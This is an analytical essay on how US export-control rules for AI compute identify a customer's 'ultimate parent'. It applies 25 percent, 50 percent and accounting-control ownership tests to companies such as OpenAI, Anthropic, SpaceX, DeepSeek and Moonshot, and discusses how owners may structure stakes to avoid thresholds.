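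It makes sense to treat such a stake as evidence that the investor may be a parent. A Chinese investor with 3 percent and no other rights can hardly be one, but an investor with 45 percent might be, and a provider that had found the stake could not easily say later that it didn't know of the connection. The provider would therefore have to read the shareholder agreements, find out who appoints the directors, and decide for itself what "parent" means. A cautious provider would apply for a licence or turn the customer away, so some independent companies would lose access to chips. A Chinese investor that directed a developer through an unwritten understanding could still go unnoticed.

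### Whose chips count toward the threshold

It is also unclear whether the 12,000,000 TPP is a total for all the covered companies in a data centre or a separate allowance for each. BIS's introduction describes the control as covering significant computing power provided to "an entity" headquartered in the listed countries, but refers to "companies" when describing later changes of use. Wiley's summary uses the singular and Morrison Foerster's uses the plural. The term "aggregate TPP" does not resolve this, because the instructions for licence applications, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, use it to mean only the sum of the individual chips' TPP.

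A hypothetical Malaysian data centre rents H100s to four customers. M1 and M2 are subsidiaries of the Chinese company M and rent 400 chips each. N, an unrelated Chinese company, rents 300. K, a Singapore company without foreign owners, rents 2,000, which do not count because K is not a covered company. Whether the data centre needs a licence depends on how the threshold applies to the other three.

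| How the threshold applies | Chips counted | Total TPP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To all covered companies together | M1, M2 and N: 1,100 | 17.4 million | Yes |
| To each group with one ultimate parent | M1 and M2: 800 | 12.7 million | Yes |
| | N: 300 | 4.8 million | No |
| To each company separately | M1: 400 | 6.3 million | No |
| | M2: 400 | 6.3 million | No |
| | N: 300 | 4.8 million | No |

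If the threshold applies to all covered companies together, the data centre has to cut 343 of their chips to get back to 757. If it applies to each group, cutting 43 of M's chips is enough. If it applies to each company, the data centre can keep all three customers as they are, and M could create a third subsidiary and rent 700 more chips through it.

Read literally, the singular phrase "an entity" whose ultimate parent is in a listed country points to the last of these. The ultimate parent then determines only whether M1 is covered, not whether M1's chips are added to M2's. That would leave the same gap as a rule that treats every contract as a separate customer. The government is very unlikely to have intended this, since the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on buying chips.

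A single total for the data centre prevents this kind of splitting without anyone having to work out which firms are affiliates. It also counts M and N together even if they are rivals that would never train a model together, and N might lose its chips because M wanted more. BIS may accept that, since its concern is how much American computing power reaches companies from the listed countries, whoever they are. But BIS also justified the threshold by the computing power needed to train or run advanced models. That reasoning better supports a separate total for each group, because 15 unrelated companies with 60 chips each cannot train an advanced model without coordinating.

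Earlier BIS regulations were clearer that a group's chips count together. One condition barred certain approved data centre operators from placing more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside a set of countries. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, the calculation included chips owned by "the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". That wording still doesn't define a parent, and it could be read to leave out sister firms.

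A tier rule for all compute customers could not use a single total for the data centre, because without a list of covered countries that total would include every customer there. The rule would need a total for each group, so it would have to define a group.

### Reactions to the rule

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as an important step against gaps that China had exploited for years, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Others were struck by how the government made it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations,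 a think tank, told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the 132-page rule also took effect without the usual prior notice and comment.

Within weeks of the rule, companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia reportedly told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers may move training back to China and run their finished models abroad. These effects are hard to attribute to the ultimate parent test, because the US introduced the new licences for chips sent to Malaysia and its neighbours on the same day.

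Some of the chips have gone on sale, and Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that a seller called GPU Mart credits the rule with a surge in sales of Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the H100. If a buyer turns out to have a parent in a listed country, nobody can cut off its access to the chips, as a provider could if it were renting them.

Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals are contestable. It advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power, and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest. Because this is an interim final rule, BIS can revise it after reading the comments. It could then define "ultimate parent" and decide whether to total computing power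 by data centre or by group.

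## The three tests applied to AI companies

The companies that train large AI models have more unusual ownership structures than P and its affiliates. This comparison uses six real cases, with figures from late 2026 where companies have published them and older figures, with their dates, otherwise.

Each case goes through three tests, the first in two versions. One version of the 25 percent test counts only people as owners, as banks do, and the other counts any holder, including companies, funds and foundations. The 50 percent test counts shares, as OFAC does, and adds up stakes only if one group holds them. The accounting test uses the IFRS 10 definition of control for every company, although American companies report under other rules. A link between two parties counts as correct if one could tell the other what to train, or if the same person could tell both what to train.

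### OpenAI, its Foundation and Microsoft

OpenAI's commercial arm is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. According to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26 percent of the company and Microsoft owns 27 percent. Only the Foundation appoints the board.

If any holder counts, the 25 percent test links OpenAI to both the Foundation and Microsoft. The link to the Foundation is correct, because the Foundation picks the directors and can therefore change what OpenAI trains. Microsoft trains its own models, so linking it to OpenAI would wrongly add together the compute of two developers that each choose their own projects. 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, summarises the two companies' October 2025 agreement. OpenAI remained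 Microsoft's partner for frontier models, and Microsoft kept exclusive rights to intellectual property and to offering the models through its Azure cloud until artificial general intelligence arrives. Those rights cover the use of OpenAI's models and do not let Microsoft decide which models OpenAI trains.

If only people count as owners, OpenAI has no owner under this test. The Foundation has no shareholders, and nobody owns nearly enough of Microsoft to hold a quarter of OpenAI through it. The test correctly excludes Microsoft but also excludes the Foundation, which it should count.

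The 50 percent test gives the same two results. The Foundation and Microsoft together hold 53 percent, but a rule would add their stakes only if they acted as a group, and they negotiate with each other as separate parties.

Only the accounting test correctly classifies OpenAI's relationships with both the Foundation and Microsoft. The Foundation is OpenAI's parent because its right to appoint directors gives it power over the company and its shares give it returns. Microsoft has treated its stake as giving it significant influence and has not consolidated OpenAI.

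The OpenAI Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes in OpenAI are also very close to the 25 percent line. The Foundation would fall below it if OpenAI issued new shares equal to a little over 4 percent of the existing ones and the Foundation bought none. For Microsoft the figure is 8 percent. OpenAI has sold shares to other investors since October 2025, so one or both stakes may already be under the line. If both are, the any-holder test would drop a correct link along with the false one. The Foundation also has rights to more shares, which a count of current shares leaves out. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values those rights at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, in addition to $140.2 billion of equity.

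### Anthropic, its trust and its cloud suppliers

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg 2026), Amazon then held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, all in non-voting Class N shares.

Ordinary investors in Anthropic hold Class A shares with one vote each. Two other classes carry votes but no claim on profits, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds Class T shares, which let it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Founder LLC, a company organised by the seven co-founders, holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other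 directors.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists seven board seats before the listing, with four for the trust, two for common shareholders and one for preferred shareholders. One of the trust's seats was vacant in early October, so its appointees held only three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. The vacancy made little difference to who had control, because the trust could fill the seat and IFRS 10 counts such a right even if its holder has not used it. The trust can also block major decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article.

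All four tests correctly count Amazon and Google separately from Anthropic. Neither investor owns as much as 25 percent of Anthropic or has voting rights, and both account for their stakes as investments. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon gained $62.9 billion on its private investments, chiefly its Anthropic shares, between January and September 2026, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion. A parent that consolidated Anthropic would report Anthropic's revenue and costs line by line, and would not book a gain each time Anthropic's shares rose.

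The trust is not Anthropic's parent under any of the three tests. It has no share of the profits, so its stake is zero under both percentage tests, and it has no returns, so it is not a parent under IFRS 10. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general votes, and Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, but those votes elect only a minority of the board. An accountant applying IFRS 10 would probably conclude that nobody controls Anthropic. The trust would probably qualify as an ultimate parent under the merger-review definition, which includes the power to appoint at least half of the directors.

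No Anthropic founder meets the people-only version of the 25 percent test. Weinberg and Pau, reporters at The Information, wrote that the co-founders hold small stakes compared with other technology founders. Counting votes, as the EU does, would not obviously change that result. If the seven co-founders had equal shares of the Founder LLC, each would have about 7 percent of Anthropic's general votes through it.

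### SpaceX, xAI and Tesla

Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla. SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, and all four tests correctly count SpaceX and xAI as one customer. Tesla, a separate listed company, trains models for driving and for robots.

金融界's *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026) reports Musk's holdings from a US Securities and Exchange Commission filing. At the end of June he controlled about 6.42 billion SpaceX shares, including share awards and options, or 48.4 percent of the company. About 849 million of them were Class A shares and the rest were Class B, which have ten votes each, so he had more than 85 percent of the votes. He held just under 20 percent of Tesla and has said he wants about 25 percent of its votes.

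Musk meets the 25 percent threshold at SpaceX but not at Tesla, so both versions of that test count the companies as separate customers. The US rule's control prong might count them as one if both companies named Musk as their senior manager, but each could name someone else.

Under the 50 percent test, Musk does not count as SpaceX's owner because he holds 48.4 percent of the shares, even though he can make major decisions there alone. An AI developer he owned outright would therefore count as unrelated to SpaceX. Counting votes instead of shares would fix that mistake, but Tesla would still not count as an affiliate.

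The accounting test would not group Tesla with Musk's other companies either. With a fifth of Tesla's votes, Musk could win a vote alone only if turnout were below 40 percent, so he is unlikely to have power over Tesla as the IASB defines it. IFRS 10 also does not require individuals to publish consolidated accounts.

It's hard to see SpaceX and Tesla as independently directed, although none of the four tests links them. As chief executive of both, Musk could set the aims of both companies' training runs, move engineers between them or ask one to train a model that the other needs. Tesla's board could overrule or dismiss him, so his power there is weaker than at SpaceX. Still, a provider would have to conclude that one person could combine the two companies' compute, at least until Tesla's board objected.

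According to *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026), the boards of Tesla and SpaceX formed special committees in October 2026 to explore a merger. If the companies merged, every test would count them as one customer from that day, and the same chief executive would still direct the same teams.

### Meta and Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49 percent nonvoting stake in Scale AI, which prepares and labels training data for AI developers. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work and kept a seat on Scale's board.

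Meta and Scale count as one customer under the any-holder version of the 25 percent test. They count as separate customers under the 50 percent test, because Meta's stake is one percentage point too small. They are also separate under the accounting test, because Meta's nonvoting shares give it no power over Scale unless a contract does, and Meta has reported the stake as an investment.

The people-only version of the test gives different results under EU and US rules. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's shares, and Meta owns 49 percent of Scale, so his indirect stake in Scale is 0.13 × 0.49 = 6 percent, far below the US threshold. But his shares carry a majority of Meta's votes. The EU rule treats a person who controls a company as a beneficial owner of any firm in which that company holds a large enough stake. Meta's 49 percent is large enough, so Zuckerberg is a beneficial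 owner of Scale, and the test counts Meta and Scale as one customer.

Meta and Scale are probably not under one direction, so counting them as one customer looks wrong. Scale kept its own management and customers, although some large customers cut ties after the deal. Wang's roles at Meta and on Scale's board are a reason to ask questions, but one director among several cannot decide what Scale does. An error in either direction would matter little, because Scale's main business is data and it needs far less compute than Meta.

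### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

Liang Wenfeng launched the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). DeepSeek took outside money twice in 2026. Liang himself put a controlling share into the first round, which raised more than $7 billion and closed in June (Dina 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Liang repeatedly told investors that he remained committed to pursuing artificial general intelligence (Jiang 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

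The second round shows how a founder can raise a large amount of money without giving up votes. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, traced the round through Chinese company records in November. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from about 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan, and a limited partnership with 31 new partners became a shareholder. In a limited partnership, the general partner makes the decisions and the others mostly supply money. Here the general partner is a company in which Liang owns 99 percent. The same company runs the partnership through which investors invested in the first round.

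Tencent and the battery maker CATL, the largest outside partners, each supplied 9.57 percent of the new partnership's capital. That is a share of the partnership, not of DeepSeek. If the partnership took all the new capital, it holds

(19.92 − 16.45) / 19.92 ≈ 17.4 percent

of DeepSeek, and Tencent's part of that is 0.0957 × 0.174 ≈ 1.7 percent. Tencent reportedly also put about 10 billion yuan into the first round, when investors valued DeepSeek at around 330 billion. That stake, about 3 percent then, would be about 2.5 percent after the second round, so Tencent has roughly 4 percent in all. State capital supplied 27 percent of the second round, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* names some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. A provider in a hurry might read 27 percent as a stake over the 25 percent line, but it comes to less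 than 5 percent of DeepSeek.

The two rounds together sold about 30 percent of the company, so the earlier owners kept at least 70 percent. Liang would have less than a quarter of DeepSeek only if he owned less than 36 percent of what they kept. That is very unlikely, since he is the founder and all these reports describe him as being in control. DeepSeek and High-Flyer therefore probably count as one customer under both versions of the 25 percent test, assuming that Liang also owns a quarter of High-Flyer. The result of the 50 percent test is less certain. Liang would need half of High-Flyer and about 72 percent of the earlier owners' part of DeepSeek, or somewhat less if his own first-round investment is counted.

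Consolidated accounts would not combine the two firms, because the link between them is Liang personally and no company sits above both. This is the gap for individual owners in IFRS 10, and here it omits a widely reported link. A control test that allowed a person to be the parent would cover it, since Liang controls DeepSeek through the general partner as well as his own shares.

### Moonshot and Alibaba

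Alibaba sells cloud computing, trains the Qwen models and invests in other developers. Its annual report for the year to March 2024 listed a stake of about 36 percent in Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. Moonshot has raised more money since, so the stake is probably smaller now. It would be under 25 percent if Moonshot had increased its number of shares by more than 44 percent and Alibaba had bought none of the new ones.

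The any-holder test counts Moonshot and Alibaba as one customer, based on Alibaba's 2024 stake in Moonshot. This is probably wrong, because Moonshot's founders run the company and its models compete with Alibaba's Qwen. The other three tests count the two companies separately. Alibaba reported its stake as an investment, not a subsidiary. Moonshot does not publish its shareholder agreement, and the answer could change if that agreement gives Alibaba a veto over budgets or a right to name directors.

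*From CXMT to Zhipu AI, Alibaba's strategic investments are paying off* (Chen, 2026) describes Alibaba's growing portfolio of AI and chip companies, including Zhipu, which, like Alibaba, develops large models. A threshold low enough to count each of these stakes would put several competing Chinese developers into one group.

### The results

The table lists ten pairs from the six cases. "Missed" marks a missed link and "false" a false link. The OpenAI results use the October 2025 stakes.

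| Pair | Under one direction? | 25%, people only | 25%, any holder | 50% of shares | Accounting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and its Foundation | Yes | Separate (missed) | Joined | Separate (missed) | Joined |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | No | Separate | Joined (false) | Separate | Separate |
| Anthropic and its trust | Yes | Separate (missed) | Separate (missed) | Separate (missed) | Probably separate (missed) |
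| Anthropic and Amazon | No | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Anthropic and Google | No | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| SpaceX and xAI | Yes | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| SpaceX and Tesla | Probably | Separate (missed) | Separate (missed) | Separate (missed) | Separate (missed) |
| Meta and Scale AI | Probably not | US: separate; EU: joined (false) | Joined (false) | Separate | Separate |
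| DeepSeek and High-Flyer | Yes | Joined | Joined | Unclear | Separate (missed) |
| Moonshot and Alibaba | Probably not | Separate | Unclear (false if joined) | Separate | Separate |

The any-holder version misses two pairs, and the other three tests miss three each. However, the any-holder version is the only test that produces false links under every version of the rules, and one of those links is between two of the industry's biggest users of compute. The ten pairs are awkward cases rather than a random sample. Most customers are ordinary subsidiaries like xAI, which every test classifies correctly.

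Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust does not change a compute total, because neither is a significant compute customer (the Foundation's grants in 2025 came to about $41 million). It would matter if either body gained the power over a second developer that it has over its current one. SpaceX and Tesla both have compute to count, as do DeepSeek and High-Flyer, so missing either of those links does change a total. The published accounts test misses both links, and the 25 percent test misses one.

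Lowering the any-holder threshold would not identify the trust or Musk's control of Tesla without adding many more false links. At 10 percent, the threshold some commenters wanted from FinCEN, the test would link SpaceX to Tesla through Musk. It would also link Anthropic to Amazon and Google, whose Nova and Gemini models compete with Claude. If the rule followed links from firm to firm, Amazon and Google would count as one customer because both had invested in Anthropic.

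### What defeats the percentages

Special voting shares are the most obvious problem for ownership thresholds. A shareholding usually indicates power because each share carries one vote, but three of these companies have deliberately separated votes from ownership. Musk has 48 percent of SpaceX's shares and more than 85 percent of its votes. Amazon has 14.6 percent of Anthropic's shares and no votes. The Founder LLC has 50.1 percent of the general votes and no share of the profits.

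A rule could count votes instead. That works for SpaceX, and it correctly gives zero for Amazon, for Google and for Meta's stake in Scale. At Anthropic it picks the wrong holder, since the Founder LLC would pass the 50 percent line by a tenth of a point while the trust, which elects most of the board, had no general votes. Shareholders can also transfer their votes without transferring their shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities that own Anthropic stock have given its chief executive irrevocable proxies to vote their shares.

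Percentage thresholds fail for a different reason with the trust and the Foundation, whose power does not come from the size of any holding. The Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's board if its stake fell to 5 percent, as long as it kept the same appointment rights, and Anthropic's trust needs no stake. A test based on who can appoint and remove most of the directors identifies both. This test is simple, and its result doesn't change when a company issues new shares.

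Suppliers that are also investors are the hardest of the three. Anthropic must pay Google at least about $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Lichtenberg. That averages more than $16 billion a year to Google and $11 billion a year to Amazon. In a May statement, Anthropic (2026) called Amazon's cloud business its "primary cloud provider and training partner". Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it another $6.0 billion at the end of that year, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026).

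A supplier has some influence over the compute for a training run. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its cloud providers may put their own needs, or those of competitors in which they have invested, ahead of Anthropic's. A delay in delivering chips could postpone a run or make it smaller. But the supplier would not choose which model Anthropic trains, and Anthropic can get compute elsewhere. It also rents chips from SpaceX, which trains rival models and supplies two of Anthropic's large clusters.

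Anthropic's chip suppliers also help finance it. Broadcom agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash for chip rent. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's funding also depends on milestones. These terms give the suppliers a strong interest in how fast Anthropic grows, but none of the reported terms lets them choose its research. IFRS 10 treats most such rights as lender protections, which seems right here. The British sanctions test might produce a different result for a developer that got all its chips and most of its money from one supplier.

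These arrangements also make the provider's job awkward. Amazon would have to decide whether Anthropic belongs in Amazon's group while holding about $161 billion of Anthropic shares (at the listing price), whose value depends on Anthropic's growth. It would also see only the compute that Anthropic uses in Amazon's data centres.

### How easy is a percentage to check?

Defenders of percentage tests usually argue that a provider can apply them from a list of owners, without reading shareholder agreements or judging who influences whom. This works well for Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. Amazon did not disclose its percentage before the listing, so Fortune (2026) could only estimate it in June, at somewhere in the mid-to-high teens. Fortune knew Google's stake of roughly 14 percent from court documents. Even these rough figures are enough to decide the result, because both are well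 under 25 percent. The last preliminary filing, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) describes, differed slightly from the final prospectus, but the difference did not affect the result.

The defence is much weaker near a threshold, and many of these holdings are near one. The OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent and Microsoft's 27 percent of OpenAI, Meta's 49 percent in Scale, Musk's 48.4 percent in SpaceX and the Founder LLC's 50.1 percent of Anthropic's votes are all within two points of 25 or 50 percent. Amazon would also be in that range, with 23.6 percent of Anthropic, if it converted all its convertible notes into shares. It can convert them only while its stake is no more than 12 percent, a limit it chose not to waive for the listing.

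A provider therefore needs rules on what to count. Musk's 48.4 percent includes options and share awards, Microsoft's 27 percent is calculated as if every convertible holding had become ordinary shares, and Amazon's 14.6 percent leaves out most of its notes. Each convention is reasonable, but a company close to the threshold could choose whichever one helped it. To apply one convention to every company, a provider would need the terms of the notes and options, which the percentage test was supposed to make unnecessary. Companies do not always publish those terms, and Anthropic's filing blacks out several conversion prices.

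It was sometimes easier to find out who appoints a company's board than who owns how much of it. In early October, anyone could use Anthropic's certificate of incorporation to list who filled each of its seven board seats, while Amazon's exact stake was still unknown outside the company. The OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint OpenAI's board is public and has not changed, but the ownership percentages may have. At DeepSeek, the same company records list the 31 investors and show who owns the general partner.

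The agreements still matter for determining whether anyone can revoke the appointment right. On 7 October, loops presumed that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust, but it could not see the trust's terms. Bilanz still called the trust opaque on 22 October, and Anthropic published the agreement with its filing four days later. Scale and Moonshot are private and have published neither a full list of owners nor their shareholder agreements, so a provider would have to ask them for both.

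The defence therefore holds for most customers, because the ownership stakes in them are clearly small or clearly large, but it holds less often for the developers that a compute threshold is meant to identify.

### Which test finds who directs training

The accounting test of control comes closest. It is the only one of the four that gives different answers for the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, whose stakes are one percentage point apart but whose power over the company is very different. It also creates no false links in these cases. But its advantage comes from the definition of control, not from the accounts. If control is defined exactly as in IFRS 10, the test misses as many pairs as the 50 percent test.

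Two changes to the test would fix most of these errors. If it allowed people to be parents, it would join DeepSeek to High-Flyer, and if it allowed a body to be a parent without receiving any returns, it would count Anthropic's trust as its parent. The only remaining error among the ten pairs is SpaceX and Tesla, which are linked by an executive's job rather than a right attached to shares. Adding a shared chief executive as a ground for joining two firms would correct it. Extending that ground to anyone who is an executive at one firm and a director of the other would also join Meta to Scale through Wang, so the wording would need care.

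If the aim is only to add up compute, the 50 percent test works better than its three misses suggest, because two of them involve entities that buy almost no compute. Its weakness is holdings like Musk's, where someone has less than half the shares but nearly all the votes.

The three tests show who could direct training but not who actually does. The founders, managers and research leads of these companies decide day to day which models to train, and none of the companies publishes a record of who approved a given run. A board appointed by a foundation may never discuss one. Conversely, a partner's engineers may help run training on hardware the partner designed, and the share register, votes and list of directors would not show how much those engineers decided. A provider that needs to know this has to ask the people who run the cluster.

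## How each test holds up against minority stakes and hidden owners

Once a compute threshold depends on ownership, some owners will choose a structure that keeps them under it. The tests differ in what these owners must give up. An owner can sometimes avoid the 25 percent test and still direct the firm by splitting the shares among several names. To avoid the 50 percent test, the owner must give up the formal majority but can still direct the firm. The accounting test is meant to cover any owner who keeps power over the firm.

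### The price of leaving each test

In FinCEN's example, five siblings each own 20 percent of a company. If they owned two AI developers this way, and each developer named a different sibling as its manager, the people-only version of the 25 percent test would find no owner in common. The siblings would still hold all the shares and votes in both developers, and if they usually agreed, they could run the two as one business. The EU regulation could cover them because it also counts control through informal agreements and family relationships, but a provider would first have to learn how the family makes its decisions.

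This works only if the siblings really own their shares. The US rule counts indirect ownership, so if the other four hold their shares on Benton's behalf, he owns the whole company, and a form that leaves him out is false.

With ordinary shares, a majority owner can also escape the 50 percent test while losing almost no influence. Suppose a company owns 51 percent of a developer, thousands of small investors own the rest, and every share has one vote. If the company sells 2 percent, it gives up 2 percent of the profits and the test no longer links the two firms. Its power on the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often a holder's votes decide the outcome, falls only from 1 to 0.49/0.51 = 0.96. To escape the any-holder version of the 25 percent test, the company would have to go below 25 percent, where its index is 0.33, so it would lose much more influence.

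Special voting shares remove that difference. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder with a fraction *s* of the shares has a majority of the votes when

10*s* > 1 − *s*, that is, when *s* > 1/11 ≈ 9.1 percent

Firm D's founder is just past that point, with 10 percent of the shares and 53 percent of the votes. A rule that counts shares would put the founder far below both thresholds, even though the founder has lost no control.

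Under IFRS 10, the company that sold down to 49 percent is still the parent, because the other owners are too scattered to outvote it. To stop being the parent, it would have to let someone else choose the directors or set the budget. If that person is independent, the holder has lost control and the firms should count separately, but if that person takes the holder's instructions, the standard treats them as a de facto agent and the firms still count as one customer. The test can still miss some cases, such as a friendly investor with a veto or a trust that earns no returns. In most cases, though, an owner who wants to keep directing a firm without meeting the control test has to hide something.

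Using a control test instead of a 50 percent rule changes the legal position more than the practical one. An owner who stops at 49 percent has complied with a 50 percent rule, so the regulator has nothing to punish. Hiding an agreement from a control test involves a false declaration, which the regulator can punish, but only after discovering it.

### Sanctioned owners who sold down

The best evidence on what owners do near a threshold comes from sanctions, where the consequences of being above it are severe. On 6 April 2018 OFAC listed the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and companies it linked to him, including the energy and metals group En+ and the aluminium producer Rusal. To get the companies off the list, Deripaska agreed to cut his stake in En+ from about 70 percent to 44.95 percent.

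OFAC did not treat that as enough. It also capped Deripaska's votes at 35 percent, with independent trustees voting the rest of his shares, and required a mostly independent board and regular reports. It removed the companies from the sanctions list on 27 January 2019 but kept him on it. If OFAC had never listed En+ by name, a sale that cut his stake to 49.9 percent would have taken the company outside the 50 percent rule without any of these conditions.

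Many in Congress thought even these terms left Deripaska in charge. The *New York Times* reported that he and shareholders allied with him would still own a majority. The House voted 362 to 53 to block the deal, and the Senate fell three votes short of the 60 needed. The dispute was over whose stakes to add together, which a compute rule would also have to specify.

In a second case, the owner gave up his stake. Andrey Melnichenko founded the fertiliser maker EuroChem and the coal producer SUEK, and a trust held both. Reuters reported that he withdrew as the trust's beneficiary the day before the EU sanctioned him in March 2022, and that his wife took his place. The EU sanctioned her that June. Between March and June, a test based only on his own stake would not have linked him to either company.

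Officials responded to both cases by using their power to name particular people and companies. Naming them takes time and requires monitoring. A compute provider has no such power, so if its counting rule relied on a percentage alone, the provider would have no way to respond to either case.

Ownership registers are badly suited to showing how many owners hold stakes just below a threshold. The British register of people with significant control records holdings in bands, the lowest of which runs from more than 25 percent up to 50 percent. It therefore doesn't distinguish someone with 26 percent from someone with 49, and it usually omits someone with 24. Even exact figures would not show whether an owner was avoiding the threshold, because a buyer may stop at 49 percent to leave the founders in charge or to keep a firm's losses out of its own accounts. Meta's 49 percent stake in Scale AI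 is not evidence of avoidance by itself.

When BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in 2025, news outlets quoted an estimate by the data company WireScreen that the rule would cover about 20,000 Chinese companies, compared with about 1,300 listed by name. If that is roughly right, the list of names covered less than a tenth of the firms that listed companies own. The estimate counts only firms that are at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, so it doesn't show how many buyers have a listed company as a 30 or 45 percent shareholder.

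### Commerce's warning signs

BIS expected owners to sell shares to get below the ownership threshold, so the Affiliates Rule also attached duties to smaller stakes. It did this through red flags, the export regulators' term for circumstances that should make a seller suspect that goods will reach someone who isn't allowed to have them. The rule, as published in the Federal Register, describes two red flags with different consequences.

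The first warning applies when a listed company has a significant minority stake in a foreign buyer, or other significant ties to it, such as shared directors. The seller must look further before going ahead, but the buyer is not automatically restricted. The second applies when the seller cannot determine what percentage of the buyer a listed company owns. As described above, the seller must then settle the question or get a licence, unless an exception applies. A later notice in the Federal Register (2025) calls the second warning Red Flag 29.

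If the first warning were applied to compute, P's 30 percent stake in D would give the provider a reason to ask who directs D's training, but D would stay outside P's group until the provider found an answer. An owner who sells down to 49 percent would therefore avoid the rule, but the provider would still have reason to ask who directs the firm's training.

The first warning, however, has no fixed outcome. An exporter may investigate and find a 45 percent stake, two shared directors and no sign that goods are being diverted. BIS gives no figure for how much influence is too much, so the exporter has to decide.

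Both warnings also apply only if the seller already knows about a listed owner, so neither applies when the owner is hidden. BIS guidance for chip sellers instead treats it as a red flag if a cloud company "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. This warning applies even if the seller has not found an owner. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) goes further for some chip licences. Applicants must list remote users in eight countries, including China and Russia, and remote users whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them.

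A dishonest customer can sign a false assurance, but it is much easier to show later that a signed statement was false than to show that a silent customer had a duty to speak.

As of December 2026, all of this is weaker in practice than on paper because BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule, which introduced Red Flag 29, until 10 January 2027.

### What a provider can find out

The tests require different facts, and some are much easier for a provider to get than others. In the United States, the easiest source would have been a federal register of beneficial owners. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and from 1 January 2024 FinCEN required most companies to report their beneficial owners to the register. Courts suspended the requirement more than once in the winter of 2024–25.

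On 26 March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its beneficial owners. *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) kept the duty for foreign companies registered to do business in the country, but even they no longer have to report owners who are US persons. FinCEN had earlier estimated the first-year labour cost of the original rule at $21.7 billion, and after a change of administration the Treasury concluded that the information was not worth the burden of reporting it. The exemption was an interim rule that drew 137 comments, and FinCEN said it intended to issue a final version within the year.

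The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. A Delaware subsidiary of a foreign parent counts as domestic, so it is exempt from reporting. If P's companies A, B and C were all formed in Delaware, no federal register would connect them, even if P were in Shanghai.

The loss of FinCEN's register affects regulators more than compute providers. A cloud company could not have searched it, because it was open only to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, to banks and similar institutions. A regulator could have used it to check whether a provider had counted a group correctly. Banks still collect ownership information under their own rules, but each keeps it in its own files.

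Indicator's *Finding the real owner of a company* (2026) reports that the EU's highest court ended general public access to European ownership registers in 2022 because it found the exposure a serious interference with privacy. A 2024 directive restores access for people with a legitimate interest, and member states had until July 2026 to apply that part of it. Those people include businesses that are about to deal with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering. A compute provider that wanted the information to add up affiliated firms' operations might not qualify, so a compute rule in the EU would need its own right of access.

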